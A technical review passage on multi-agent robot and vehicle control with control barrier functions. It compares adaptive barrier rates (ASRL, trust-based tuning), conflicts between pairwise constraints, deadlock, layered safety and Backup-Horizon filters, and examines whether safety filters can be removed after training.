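In the simulated crowd described in the introduction, changing γ alone decided whether the ego robot reached its goal. Berducci and colleagues use this example to argue for adapting γ. They choose γ with reinforcement learning because the other agents may react many steps after γ changes, and a rule that considers only the next step can't anticipate those reactions.

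### How ASRL sets the barrier rate

Adaptive Safe Reinforcement Learning (ASRL) appeared as a preprint in 2023 and at the robotics conference ICRA in 2024. At each step, a neural network condenses the last five observations into a short list of features, then uses them to produce a nominal action and a value of γ as separate outputs. A safety filter corrects the nominal action, using this γ in its barrier condition. In the crowd, the nominal action is a nearby waypoint. In a car race, it is a sideways position on the track and a target speed.

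During training, the algorithm treats γ as an additional action. It tries different values and becomes more likely to choose those that lead to more reward or fewer collisions. It needs no recorded examples of the other agents' behaviour.

An engineer still has to supply h. For the crowd, it is a braking margin:

h = √( a_max (distance − minimum distance) ) − closing speed,

where a_max is the ego robot's maximum braking. The formula doesn't count on the other robot to brake. If the robots are 4 m apart, the minimum is 1 m and the ego robot can brake at 1 m/s², it permits a closing speed of 1.7 m/s. That is well below the 2.4 m/s from which one braking robot could just stop in time.

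### Why γ may change at every step

The invariance proof for a fixed γ multiplies the same factor 1 − γ again and again. If γₜ is the rate at step t, the same argument gives

h(sₜ) ≥ (1 − γₜ₋₁)(1 − γₜ₋₂) … (1 − γ₀) h(s₀).

Each factor lies between 0 and 1, so the product can't be negative if h(s₀) isn't. For example, if h starts at 3 and the rates are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5, h is at least 2.4 after the first step, 0.48 after the second and 0.24 after the third. The rate can jump from one step to the next, even at random, because the proof doesn't require it to vary smoothly.

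This is an important advantage over learning h itself, because γ doesn't affect which states are in the safe set. As long as the filter finds a solution at every step, the robot stays in the safe set even if an untrained network outputs a bad γ.

In a crowd, however, the filter may have no solution. Suppose h, the distance above the minimum, is 0.5 m. With γ = 0.2, the condition allows h to fall by at most 0.1 m in the next step. If the neighbour advances 0.3 m and the ego robot can retreat only 0.1 m, h falls by at least 0.2 m. ASRL therefore adds a slack variable, which lets the filter violate the condition by some amount when no action satisfies it. The filter then always returns an action, but the invariance proof no longer holds once the slack is in use.

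### The limit on violations

ASRL looks for the highest expected reward subject to

P( h falls below zero at any point in the run ) ≤ d.

In practice, training counts collisions instead of negative values of h. It assigns each run a 1 if the ego agent collides and a 0 otherwise, so the average is the share of runs with a collision. In the experiments, the limit d on this average was 0.25, so a policy that crashed in a quarter of its runs would still have met it.

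Training uses a Lagrangian multiplier λ as the price of collisions, but updates it differently from the basic method described earlier. If J_c is the current collision rate, the rule is

λ = max(0, K_P (J_c − d) + K_I I + K_D (change in J_c since the last update)),

where I is the running total of past excesses over the limit, which can't fall below zero. This is a PID rule, named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms. The integral term alone would give the basic method, in which the price is still high when the agents get back to the limit. The proportional term depends only on the current excess and disappears along with it. With the values from the crowd experiment, K_P = 10 and K_I = K_D = 0.1, a falling collision rate would give:

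| Collision rate | Proportional | Integral | Derivative | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% (no change) | 2.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 2.02 |
| 35% | 1.00 | 0.03 | −0.01 | 1.02 |
| 25% | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.02 |

The penalty has almost vanished by the time the agents reach the limit, so they are less likely to overshoot and become too cautious. If they need a lasting penalty to stay at the limit, the integral term has to build it up, which takes many updates with these values.

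### Results in the crowd and on the track

Berducci and colleagues trained ASRL in two simulated settings, with one million steps and three training runs in each. In the crowd setting, each run had 3 to 7 robots. About half of the other robots ignored everyone, and the rest tried to stay 5 or 6 units away from every other robot, including the ego robot. The ego robot didn't know these distances, but it could observe the positions, velocities and goals of its nearest neighbours, whereas a car on a public road would have to guess its neighbours' goals.

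The other setting was F1TENTH, a simulator for small racing cars. The ego car started behind two opponents and earned reward for getting ahead of them. The opponents followed a precomputed racing line at randomly varied speeds, averaging 78% of the reference speed in the conference paper and 60% in the preprint. Because they did not react to the ego car during training, only the crowd setting tests the argument that other agents respond to boldness.

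The paper compares ASRL with six safe-learning algorithms. Three use a Lagrangian multiplier (PPO-Lagrangian, DDPG-Lagrangian and TD3-Lagrangian). CPO limits the size of each update, as MACPO does for teams. IPO adds a penalty that grows near the limit, and PPO Sauté includes safety information in the state. The on-policy algorithms, which learn only from data collected with the current policy, did not meet the collision limit in either setting. DDPG-Lagrangian and TD3-Lagrangian, which also reuse older data, were safe in the crowd but performed the task poorly. On the track, TD3-Lagrangian improved slowly but was close to the best performance by the end. ASRL reached high reward quickly and stayed near the limit, with no more collisions in total than DDPG-Lagrangian or TD3-Lagrangian.

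The published code lists a seventh baseline algorithm, PPO with the PID multiplier. It is the closest match to ASRL without a filter, but the paper's text doesn't discuss it. All the baselines also lack the motion model and handwritten h that ASRL is given from the start. Their poorer results show that a filter helps, but not whether its γ should vary.

The collision rates during training show that the filter guarantees little here. In the crowd, ASRL's collision rate started above the limit and gradually fell to it. With d = 0.25, more than a quarter of early runs ended in a collision, even though the filter was active from the first step. On the track, the rate started below the limit and rose towards it as the car learned to race. The objective gives no credit for staying below the limit, so training will allow more collisions whenever they bring more reward.

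### Fixed and optimal-decay barriers

In a second experiment, Berducci and colleagues isolated the effect of γ by replacing the learned policy with a conventional controller and training only the part of the network that chooses γ. In the crowd, the controller planned a route to the goal without accounting for the other robots, so the filter alone had to avoid them. On the track, the controller compared many possible paths around the racing line.

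They compared this version with a standard barrier, whose γ is fixed, and with an optimal-decay barrier. In an optimal-decay barrier, the filter sets γ together with the action, with a penalty for moving γ away from a preset value. In the example where h must fall by 0.2 m, the filter could raise γ from 0.2 to 0.4, and the condition would have a solution again. But it raises γ to suit the current step, without accounting for whether a bolder approach would have cleared the path ten steps later.

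The fixed and optimal-decay barriers both depend heavily on their starting values, so the researchers tested ten values of each and ran 100 simulations per value. The two barriers performed about equally well in both settings, and the learned γ outperformed them. This supports the researchers' argument that making each step feasible is not enough, because success and collisions depend on a long series of steps.

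The comparison would be more convincing if it focused on the best fixed value of γ, since an engineer with time to tune γ would use that value. The reported bars show the mean over all ten values, with the best and worst as a range. However, tuning γ for one crowd may not help in another, and a learned γ avoids this tuning.

It is also unclear what the network adapts to. To make training work in this experiment, the researchers gave it only the current observation instead of the last five. It could respond to how many robots were nearby and how fast they were moving, but it had no record of whether a particular robot had just given way. The gain therefore shows that γ should depend on the situation, but it is weaker evidence that ASRL can identify what kind of agent it is facing.

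### More opponents and unfamiliar planners

Berducci and colleagues then raced the trained car against more than the 2 opponents it had trained with. In each scenario, the car started at the back from 10 different positions and raced for 60 seconds. Its average rank was better than third with up to 8 opponents. With 9 or more, it was worse than fourth, which they attribute to the time limit.

The car also coped with faster opponents and ones that used different planners. It beat a planner that steers towards the largest gap and was competitive with the path-comparing planner from the previous experiment. All races took place on the same track because the researchers consider high-speed racing too dependent on the track for a fair test elsewhere.

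Rank measures racing performance and is a poor measure of safety. A race ended when the ego car crashed or completed the lap, and its rank was its position at that moment, so a car that overtook everyone and then hit the wall could still have received a good rank. The results suggest that the learned racing style carries over to races with more cars, but the paper gives no collision rates for these races.

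### What ASRL leaves out

The filter predicts that every other agent will keep its current velocity. Suppose two cars drive one behind the other at 5 m/s, 1.2 m apart, with a minimum distance of 1 m. Their closing speed is zero, so h is positive and the filter does not make the rear car slow down. If the front car brakes as hard as it can and the rear car does the same 0.1 s later, the gap shrinks by 0.5 m and ends at 0.7 m. The network may learn to keep a larger gap in such situations, but the filter does not require it.

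ASRL also focuses on functions h of relative degree one, where the relative degree is the number of times one must differentiate h before the agent's command appears. For a robot that controls its acceleration, distance has relative degree two, but the braking margin has relative degree one because it includes the closing speed. A higher relative degree would require several coefficients instead of one γ, and Berducci and colleagues expect the larger action space to make exploration harder.

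The ASRL experiments also involve only one learning agent. If every car on a road had learned that bold driving makes others yield, each would meet cars that don't yield the way its training partners did. ASRL would need retraining among such agents, and the experiments don't show whether training would converge on a safe policy for all of them.

### Trust in each neighbour

Parwana, Mustafa and Panagou (2022), in *Trust-based Rate-Tunable Control Barrier Functions for Non-Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, adapt the barrier rate without any training. Each robot watches its neighbours, computes a trust score for each one, and uses that score to raise or lower the rate for that neighbour alone. A robot can therefore pass close to a considerate neighbour while keeping well away from a reckless one. ASRL's equations, by contrast, use a single rate γ for the whole scene.

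A robot may meet three kinds of neighbouring agent. A cooperative agent puts safety first, an uncooperative one ignores the others and pursues its own task, and an adversarial one tries to cause a collision. A robot that treats an uncooperative neighbour as an adversary may turn back when it only needed to slow down and let the neighbour pass.

The trust score combines two observations. The margin score measures how far the neighbour's movement is from the worst movement that the robot could still compensate for. The direction score compares the neighbour's heading with the direct way to its goal, and is higher if the neighbour turns further towards safety than its goal requires. Both lie between 0 and 1. If m is the margin score, m* the desired margin score and r the direction score, then

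trust = (m − m*) r if m ≥ m*, and (m − m*)(1 − r) otherwise.

With m* = 0.5, four neighbours might receive these scores:

| Neighbour | m | r | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide margin, turns away | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Wide margin, steers closer | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Thin margin, turns away | 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.02 |
| Thin margin, steers closer | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.16 |

Positive trust gradually increases the rate and negative trust decreases it. If the robot doesn't know a neighbour's goal, it can assume the worst, that the neighbour is heading for the robot, and let trust grow as the neighbour's movements show that it isn't.

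The method works in continuous time and adjusts the number α in the condition dh/dt ≥ −αh. At the edge of the safe set, h is zero, so αh is zero whatever α is, and h can't fall any further. Parwana and colleagues use this to prove that a robot that starts in the safe set stays there, for a single constraint and unlimited commands, provided that α changes smoothly. With several neighbours, α must also grow fast enough that some command still satisfies all the constraints. If adversaries surround the robot completely, α may have to grow without limit until a collision is unavoidable.

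In the paper's simulation, three robots drove to their goals while an adversary chased one of them and two uncooperative agents crossed their paths. When α adapted to trust, all three robots stayed close to their planned routes and arrived on time. With α fixed at 0.8, they strayed from their routes and did not reach their goals. This is only one scenario, and the paper calls 0.8 very conservative, so a larger fixed α might also have worked. The published settings also conflict with the plots, which show positive trust. The settings put the desired margin score at 1.0, which the scoring function never reaches, so trust could never be positive.

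Berducci and colleagues object that the method requires the ego agent to know the others' actions in advance and leaves the exact update of the rate to the user. The second objection is fair, since the user has to choose several scoring functions and their scales. The first is slightly overstated, because Parwana and colleagues assume perfect measurements of every agent's state but only an estimate of its movement, with a known error bound. In the simulation, they assumed that an agent's velocity changes by at most 10% in 0.05 s. Trust scores let an engineer see why a robot became less cautious, which is hard to read from a neural network. However, ASRL can learn effects that no trust formula contains, such as a neighbour that gives way only when the robot moves first.

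### Adaptive rates in a cooperative team

*HMARL-CBF* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2025) trains a whole team to cooperate, rather than one ego agent among unfamiliar agents. Its controller also has two levels. The upper level chooses a skill, a short manoeuvre with its own goal and time limit. When one agent finishes its skill, it picks the next one while the others continue theirs. The lower level carries out the skill by solving a quadratic program at every step, with barrier conditions for the other agents and the surroundings.

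A network sets the parameters of this program from the agent's observation and current skill. These include the barrier rates, as in ASRL, but also the weights in the objective. ASRL's filter corrects an action the policy proposes, whereas here the program's solution is the action, so the method needs no separate nominal policy. The program can also use higher-order barrier functions, which cover the relative degrees above one that ASRL leaves out.

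Training is centralised and execution is decentralised. Agents receive one reward for completing the team's task and another for carrying out individual skills well. All agents share the same networks. Adaptation should be easier than in ASRL because the agents learn together and their neighbours will follow the same policy after training.

Ahmad and colleagues tested the method in simulated road networks where many vehicles must cross paths. They report a success and safety rate of at least 95% and better performance than existing methods in every environment. They also say the method guarantees safety at every step during training and use. A 95% rate means that up to one case in twenty failed, which is hard to reconcile with a guarantee unless those failures all had other causes, such as running out of time. The guarantee also assumes that each constraint holds when it first appears, so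 it doesn't cover a vehicle that is already too close when it comes into view. The team reward includes a penalty for safety violations, which would never apply if the barrier conditions always held.

### Newer ways to choose the rate

More recent work tries to check a rate before using it. Kim, Kee and Panagou (2025), in *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, point out that conservative rates tend to keep the filter feasible but slow the robot down, whereas aggressive ones can leave the robot without a safe action. A larger γ loosens the condition at the current step, but if the robot then drives fast towards an obstacle, full braking may no longer be enough to avoid it. Their method, Online Adaptive CBF, therefore adapts the rate during operation but first checks candidate values over a limited period ahead. ASRL has no such check and relies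 on training to make dangerous choices rare.

*Soft Actor-Critic-based Control Barrier Adaptation for Robust Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2025) is closer to ASRL. It uses reinforcement learning to adjust the rate while a robot drives, and works with any low-level controller or route planner. The policy learns in a detailed simulator together with the controller. The developers also provide an implementation for real robots that can refine the rate during use.

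*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) adapts the point at which a learned filter takes over, because such a filter may misjudge how safe an action is. The method adjusts the switching threshold to the filter's observed errors, so that the filter intervenes earlier when its predictions have been unreliable. In simulations of a car and of a standard safe-learning task, this led to fewer violations than a fixed threshold, especially in situations unlike those in training. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai describe the guarantee as soft, because it limits how often errors occur but does not rule out any particular one. They did not test the method in a crowd of reacting agents, where changing the threshold would also change what the others do next.

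## When the constraints of several agents conflict

A barrier filter, whether its rate is fixed or adaptive, protects a robot only while some action meets the barrier condition. Most of the filters described so far apply this condition to each pair of agents separately and check it one step ahead. Researchers disagree about whether such checks keep a whole group safe. Choi and colleagues consider conflicts between the constraints of different pairs the main difficulty. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, attribute more of the difficulty to looking only one step ahead.

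### Too late to brake

Suppose a car approaches a stopped car at 10 m/s. It can brake at up to 6 m/s² and adjusts its speed ten times a second. Its filter defines h as the distance minus the minimum distance and uses γ = 0.2, so this margin can shrink by at most a fifth in each step.

At 10 m/s the car covers 1 m per step, so the filter does not intervene until the margin falls below 5 m. If the margin is 5 m at one step, it is 4 m at the next. The car may then cover only 0.8 m, so it must slow to 8 m/s. The brakes can only slow it to 9.4 m/s in one step, so no available action meets the condition, even though the cars are still 4 m further apart than they need to be.

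The filter should have intervened much earlier. The car needs 7.8 m to stop, so once the margin fell below that, the car could no longer keep the minimum distance. The filter still permitted full speed at that point. As Xu and colleagues explain, the condition allows the margin to shrink by the same fraction at any speed, whereas the stopping distance grows with the square of the speed.

For robots on a line, the braking margin of Wang and colleagues solves this problem. Aircraft are harder because they can't fly below a minimum speed. Squires, Pierpaoli and colleagues (2019), in *Composition of Safety Constraints For Fixed-Wing Collision Avoidance Amidst Limited Communications*, consider two aircraft that face each other at the same height, exactly the minimum safe distance apart. They are still safe, but the distance will shrink whatever they do.

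Squires and colleagues choose an evasive manoeuvre in advance and define h as the smallest margin that would occur if the aircraft began the manoeuvre now. This h accounts for the time needed to turn. In a simulation with 20 aircraft whose planned paths would have led to collisions, the method kept every pair far enough apart.

### Caught between two robots

Looking further ahead for each pair is still not enough. Suppose robot B stands in a narrow corridor, and robots A and C approach it from opposite sides at 2 m/s. All three can accelerate and brake at 1 m/s², and they must stay at least 1 m apart. B is 2.6 m from each of the others, so it has a margin of 1.6 m on each side.

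Each pair is safe on its own. If A brakes and B accelerates away from it, they need only 1 m to match speeds. The same is true of B and C. Even A and C, which are 5.2 m apart, could stop in time if B weren't there. But B would have to move right to make room for A and left to make room for C. If it stays where it is, A and C each have only 1.6 m to stop and need 2 m. After full braking, A and C would be 1.2 m apart, but they must be at least 2 m apart to leave room for B, so some pair will break the minimum distance whatever the robots do.

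Control theorists call a state a leaky corner if it is in the safe set of every pair of agents but not in the safe set of the group. Choi and colleagues show one with three simulated air taxis. Two of them avoid each other with a pairwise filter. When a third joins, the aircraft get too close, although each pair started in a state from which it could have avoided a violation on its own. Finding leaky corners without repeating the whole calculation for the larger group is an open problem.

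Stronger brakes would have helped the robots in the corridor, but some constraints conflict no matter how strong the motors are. Suppose B runs its own filter and the conditions allow each gap to shrink by at most 0.1 m in the next step. If A and C both advance 0.2 m toward B, B has to move at least 0.1 m to the right and at least 0.1 m to the left at the same time. *A Feasibility-Enhanced Control Barrier Function Method for Multi-UAV Collision Avoidance* (2026) separates conflicts among the constraints from conflicts with the motor limits, because checking the constraints against those limits is pointless if the constraints already contradict each other.

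One remedy is to assume that less control is available when designing each constraint. *Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints* (2022) gives conditions under which constraints designed separately in this way can all be met together. In the corridor, a designer could assume that B will not help, and A and C would each need a margin of 2 m instead of 1 m. The robots would have to slow down earlier, even when only two of them are present and B could easily move away.

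### No safe action or no progress

Infeasibility means that no available action meets all the constraints. In a deadlock, the filter has a solution, but it keeps the robots where they are. Suppose two robots meet head-on at exactly the minimum distance and both policies propose driving forward. The closest safe action is to stand still. Nothing has changed by the next step, so the filter returns the same action, and the robots stay safe but never reach their goals.

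*The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (2022) shows that deadlock states lie on the boundary of the safe set, where the pull towards the goal and the push from the safety constraints cancel out. A small nudge can free the robots, but they may get stuck again, according to *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution in Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)* (2019). Both papers aim for decentralised algorithms that provably get robots out of a deadlock.

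Braking, the usual emergency response to infeasibility, can itself cause a deadlock. Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026), in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, try to prevent both infeasibility and deadlock for robots whose straight corridors cross. At most one robot may be in the crossing zone, which is larger when the robots need longer to stop. A central filter also uses a table of preferences for which robot in each pair should yield. These preferences affect the robots' speeds before any safety constraint becomes active, so two robots can avoid arriving at the same time and blocking each other.

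Rostomyan and colleagues derive conditions on the preferences and the nominal controller that rule out deadlock. Their filter, like ASRL's, uses a slack variable. Some slack is unavoidable because braking is limited, but they prove an upper bound on it and enlarge the safety margin to compensate. The result depends on a central computer and on identical robots that follow fixed straight paths.

### Layered safety

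Choi and colleagues (Robotics: Science and Systems, 2025) accept that a pairwise filter can't resolve every conflict. They therefore train the policy to avoid situations where an agent must deal with several others at once, and leave the remaining encounters to the filter.

The filter comes from reachability analysis, which calculates the states from which a system can still avoid danger. For every relative position and motion of two agents, a computer finds the smallest distance between them if both did their best to stay apart. Subtracting the required distance from this gives h. The calculation accounts for limits on acceleration and turning. For the air taxis, it ran before any flight and took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

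A second calculation assumes that the other agent does the worst it can. This gives the potential conflict range, the distance beyond which an agent can avoid another without its help. If at most one neighbour is within this range, the agent can coordinate with that neighbour while the others keep away on their own. In the corridor, this would let either A or C approach B closely, but not both.

The training reward uses this range. If two or more neighbours are inside it, the agent receives a penalty for each one that is approaching, and the penalty is larger the closer the neighbour is and the faster it approaches. There is no penalty for a single neighbour, so agents can still pass close to one another in pairs. A strict filter from the beginning would limit exploration, so the first half of training has no filter, and the filter's required distance then rises gradually from zero to its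 full value.

In operation, each agent finds the neighbour with the lowest h and filters its action for that pair only. The two agents solve the same optimisation problem, and each carries out its own part of the solution. The problem contains both nominal actions, so each agent needs the action that the other's policy proposes.

Choi and colleagues guarantee safety only for pairs of agents. Even the rule about the conflict range covers only one agent's perspective, and that agent's neighbours may get in each other's way. The range of 1.0 m in the drone experiments also looks too short. Two drones that are 1.0 m apart and flying at each other at their top speed of 1 m/s can't keep a distance of 0.5 m with the stated acceleration limit of 0.5 m/s², even if both brake and swerve. At their nominal speed of 0.5 m/s, they can if both cooperate.

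### Drones and air taxis

Layered safety, DGPPO and a conventional barrier filter all kept near-collisions at or below 0.04% of recorded moments in simulations with four drones. With eight drones that had to swap between two lines, the figures were 9.1% for DGPPO, 8.8% for the conventional filter and zero for layered safety. Each result comes from 25 runs. DGPPO had to learn its barrier without a model, so comparing it with layered safety shows the value of an accurate model as well as the value of the layers.

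Choi and colleagues also compared nine ways of training, all with the filter active during the tests. With six drones, the conflict penalty reduced the share of time a drone had several neighbours in the conflict range from 16.9% to 15.1%, and the drones reached slightly more waypoints. Penalising every intervention by the filter reduced this share to 6.9%, but the drones reached only 1.74 of three waypoints on average, compared with 2.42. With three drones, the policy trained without any penalty was slightly faster than the one trained with the conflict penalty. The conflict penalty therefore seems most useful in larger groups.

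In a flight test, three small drones had to pass through two shared waypoints before landing. A motion-capture system gave them their positions. They finished in 12.95 seconds with layered safety, but took 25.29 seconds with a policy trained without the filter, because in flight the filter kept one drone away from a waypoint that others were using and it had to come round again.

The air-taxi simulations used estimated peak traffic in the San Francisco Bay Area. In one scenario, eight aircraft merged into a single corridor, and in the other, 16 aircraft used two crossing corridors:

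| Training | Merging: travel time | Merging: near-collisions | Crossing: travel time | Crossing: near-collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter or penalty | 676 s | 0.055% | 987 s | 0.058% |
| Filter only | 618 s | 0.042% | 781 s | 0.129% |
| Filter and conflict penalty | 451 s | 0.021% | 661 s | 0.056% |

Layered safety shortened travel by a third in both scenarios. Near-collisions fell by more than half at the merge but hardly changed at the crossing, compared with training without a filter or penalty. They never fell to zero, because these aircraft can't stop and a pairwise filter can't get them out of a leaky corner.

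### Checking that everyone can still stop

Xu and colleagues aim to guarantee safety for the whole group with their Backup-Horizon Control Barrier Function (BH-CBF), which requires that all vehicles could still brake safely to a standstill. In the braking plan, every vehicle brakes as hard as it can and steers along the centre of its own route. At 50 km/h, the speed limit in their experiments, every vehicle can stop within a horizon of 26 steps of 0.1 seconds.

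Let B(s) be the smallest margin from the next step onwards if every vehicle starts this plan now. The new condition is

B(sₜ₊₁) ≥ (1 − γ) B(sₜ).

It must hold for every pair of vehicles and for every vehicle's distance from the edges of its lane. For the car that approaches a stopped car at 10 m/s, with γ = 0.2, the two conditions require:

| Margin | One-step condition | Backup-Horizon condition |
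|---|---|---|
| 13 m | keep speed | keep speed |
| 10 m | keep speed | brake at 3.3 m/s² |
| 8 m | keep speed | brake at 5.8 m/s² |
| 5 m | keep speed | too late to stop |
| 4 m | brake at 20 m/s² | too late to stop |

A car that starts far enough away and follows the Backup-Horizon condition never reaches the last two rows at this speed.

The braking plan also guarantees recursive feasibility, meaning that a filter that has a safe action now will have one at every later step. Suppose B is nonnegative for every constraint. If all vehicles brake, the plan for the next step is the rest of the current plan. Like DGPPO's barrier, B is a minimum over future moments, so it can't fall as moments drop out, and braking meets the condition. If the vehicles choose another action that meets the condition, B stays nonnegative, so they can still brake safely from the next state. The same argument applies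 to every later step.

DGPPO needs a network to predict the future margins, but here the braking plan is fixed, so the filter can calculate them directly.

The plan also removes conflicts between constraints, because the same braking action satisfies all of them. In the corridor, full braking would violate the minimum distance by 0.4 m on each side, so B is negative for both pairs. A team that started with a safe braking plan and followed the condition would never reach that state.

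### Splitting a pair constraint without exchanging actions

A central computer can check the condition for all vehicles together, but the calculation soon becomes too slow. Xu and colleagues therefore let each vehicle compute its own action. Each vehicle broadcasts its state and route once per step. Any two neighbours can then calculate both braking plans and agree on how far each may depart from its own plan.

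Checking each vehicle's departure from its braking plan against the other's unchanged plan does not rule out a collision. Suppose two vehicles, treated as points, would be 5 m apart at some moment in their braking plans, with the second 4 m east and 3 m north of the first. If only the first departs from its plan and is 4 m farther east at that moment, they are 3 m apart. If only the second departs and is 3 m farther south, they are 4 m apart, but if both depart in these ways, they collide.

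Xu and colleagues avoid this by measuring both departures along one fixed direction, the shortest line between the planned positions. Along that line, the first vehicle moves 3.2 m towards the second, and the second moves 1.8 m towards the first. These movements add up to the full 5 m, so the test reveals the danger. The actual method applies this test to the corners of rectangular vehicles at every moment of the plan.

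The vehicles then share a budget for each moment. Suppose the plans leave a gap of 3.1 m at one moment, the lowest B for the pair is 2 m and γ is 0.5. The vehicles must keep 1 m plus a fixed clearance of 0.1 m, so their shared budget is 2 m. The vehicle that has the other ahead of it gets the larger share. When one car drives 9.2 m behind another, measured between their centres, the formula gives 75% to the rear car and 25% to the front car. The rear car may therefore depart from its plan by up to 1.5 m towards the front car, and the front car by up to 0.5 m towards the rear car.

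As with the fixed split for two robots on a line, any shares that add up to 100% are safe, but a vehicle can't use its neighbour's unused share. Each vehicle can always fall back on braking, which uses none of the budget.

The proof assumes that all vehicles cooperate and that their broadcasts are reliable and arrive without delay. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 m, or 14 times the fixed clearance, in a tenth of a second, so a message one step late could matter. The proof also assumes that the motion model is exact and that braking is safe for every vehicle at the start, including any that joins later. It covers only the moments when the controller updates.

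### From training reward to recorded traffic

Xu and colleagues tested the method in simulation in four stages, using maps of a roundabout and an intersection without traffic lights in Aachen, Germany. The first three stages had 16 vehicles on the roundabout and 12 at the intersection.

They first used the braking plan only as a training reward, which penalised a vehicle whenever its action would leave no safe way to brake. They trained ten policies with this reward, ten with a one-step barrier reward and ten with a common reward based on the time left before a collision. Without a filter, the policies trained with the braking reward had 0.05 collisions per kilometre on the map used for training, compared with 0.71 for the barrier reward and 0.86 for the time-based reward. Similar numbers of vehicles reached their goals. Looking further ahead made the policies much safer, but on an unfamiliar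 map they still had 0.59 collisions per kilometre, compared with 1.61 for the barrier reward and 1.27 for the time-based reward.

For the second stage, the researchers took ten policies from an early point in training, when they were still fast and unsafe, and added different filters. Each filter ran for 60 simulated minutes across both maps. The main results were:

| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs in which safe braking was lost | Switches to full braking per 1,000 vehicle steps | Vehicles reaching their goals per second |
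|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 of 60 | – | 0.87 |
| BH-CBF with a one-step condition | 0.61 | 60 of 60 | – | 0.91 |
| Best one-step filter from earlier work | 0.25 | 60 of 60 | – | 1.12 |
| Backup filter with a fixed horizon | 0 | 14 of 60 | 3.3 | 1.19 |
| BH-CBF with each pair constraint split in half | 0 | 4 of 60 | 4.7 | 1.21 |
| Model predictive shielding | 0 | 0 of 60 | 65.7 | 1.18 |
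| Centralised BH-CBF | 0 | 0 of 60 | 7.4 | 1.21 |
| Decentralised BH-CBF | 0 | 0 of 60 | 3.3 | 1.20 |

This is the clearest evidence against checking only one step ahead. Every collision with a one-step filter followed a step in which the filter had no solution. BH-CBF still had no collisions when the researchers replaced the exact vehicle shapes with rougher ones, so the geometry did not cause the collisions. The version that split constraints in half had no collisions either, but in four runs it reached states from which the braking plan was no longer safe.

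Avoiding collisions did not slow the traffic down, since it made vehicles more likely to reach their exits. Model predictive shielding was equally safe but switched to full braking about 20 times as often, because it replaces any unsafe action with the backup instead of the closest safe action. In a separate test with 2 to 50 vehicles, the decentralised filter's average computing time rose from 3.3 to 8.0 milliseconds per step. The centralised version exceeded the available 100 milliseconds with 20 or more vehicles.

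In the third stage, the same ten policies continued training on both maps with the filter active and a penalty for each correction. None of the 20 training runs had a collision. Continued training without a filter averaged 2.29 collisions per kilometre with the time-based reward and 0.96 with the braking-plan reward. When the researchers later switched the filter off, the policies trained with the filter had 0.04 collisions per kilometre, down from 0.89 before this stage. When it was on, the filter changed 6.1% of their actions, down from 13.7%.

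The final stage used drone recordings of real traffic on the roundabout. Xu and colleagues selected 112 periods with only cars and vans, which contained 1,264 vehicles and 115 km of driving. They replaced every human-driven vehicle with a simulated one that entered at the same time, place and speed and followed the same route. The human drivers therefore served as a comparison, and the policies never interacted with them.

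Every vehicle reached its goal without a collision. The median travel time was 10.3 seconds, 14% shorter than the human drivers' 12.0 seconds. About 90% of the time saved came before the vehicles merged into the ring. At the entry, 2.0% of the policy-driven vehicles stopped, compared with 13.8% of the human-driven ones. The policies were more likely than not to enter ahead of a circulating car once it was at least 1.4 seconds away, while the threshold for human drivers was 3.9 seconds.

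This is not a fair comparison of driving skill, because the simulated vehicles knew each other's states and routes, and the filter ignored the right of way, so an entering vehicle could force a circulating one to brake. The simulated ride was also rougher, with a median jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) about four times that of the human drivers.

### What each method gives up

Pairwise checks can keep a whole group safe if they all refer to one plan that is safe for everyone. BH-CBF obtains such a plan by requiring that every vehicle be able to stop, which a fixed-wing aircraft can't do. The aircraft would need another manoeuvre that it could keep up indefinitely, such as a suitable turn, and the proof would have to be adapted. BH-CBF also depends on communication that real traffic may not provide.

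Layered safety works for vehicles that can't stop and needs no plan for the whole group, but it no longer guarantees safety once three agents interact. More cautious pair constraints can restore a guarantee, but they slow the robots down because each one has to leave enough room to stay safe even if the others don't help.

None of these three approaches comes with a proof that the agents will make progress. Stationary cars that block one another meet the Backup-Horizon condition forever. *A Capability-Aware Backup-Recoverability Filter for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Navigation* (2026), which uses backup manoeuvres for teams of different robots, does not guarantee freedom from deadlock either. Rostomyan and colleagues do guarantee it, but only with central control and fixed paths. Those restrictions may be acceptable in a warehouse, where one operator controls all the robots. On a public road,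 a vehicle would need cooperation from the others and some rule for who goes first.

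## Whether the filter can be removed after training

Xu and colleagues' vehicles had no collisions with the Backup-Horizon filter on, but had a few when it was switched off after training. Some researchers would therefore leave the filter on permanently. Others use it to teach policies and look for ways to train them to stay safe without it.

### The case for leaving it on

A filter protects robots from whatever the policy has failed to learn. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) limits the guarantee of this protection to the operational design domain, the range of conditions for which engineers designed the system. The filter keeps the system safe within those conditions, whatever the policy proposes, and still intervenes outside them but without any guarantee. A policy without a filter is only as reliable as its training data, which may not include the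 situation the robot is in.

Leaving the filter on need not reduce performance either. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a perfect filter, which changes an action only if that action could make a violation unavoidable. Such a filter blocks only unsafe behaviour, so the best policy with the filter on achieves as much reward as the best policy that is safe without it. The policy can be trained with any standard algorithm, because the filter acts as part of the environment.

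They tested this with a simulated car on two standard tasks. One filter worked like model predictive shielding, and its backup was a learned manoeuvre that stops the car. With this filter, the car never violated a constraint during training in any of five runs. It also earned at least as much reward as cars trained without a filter using CPO or soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm that also rewards a policy for keeping its actions varied. A filter with a learned safety function allowed some violations, but fewer than CPO or SAC.

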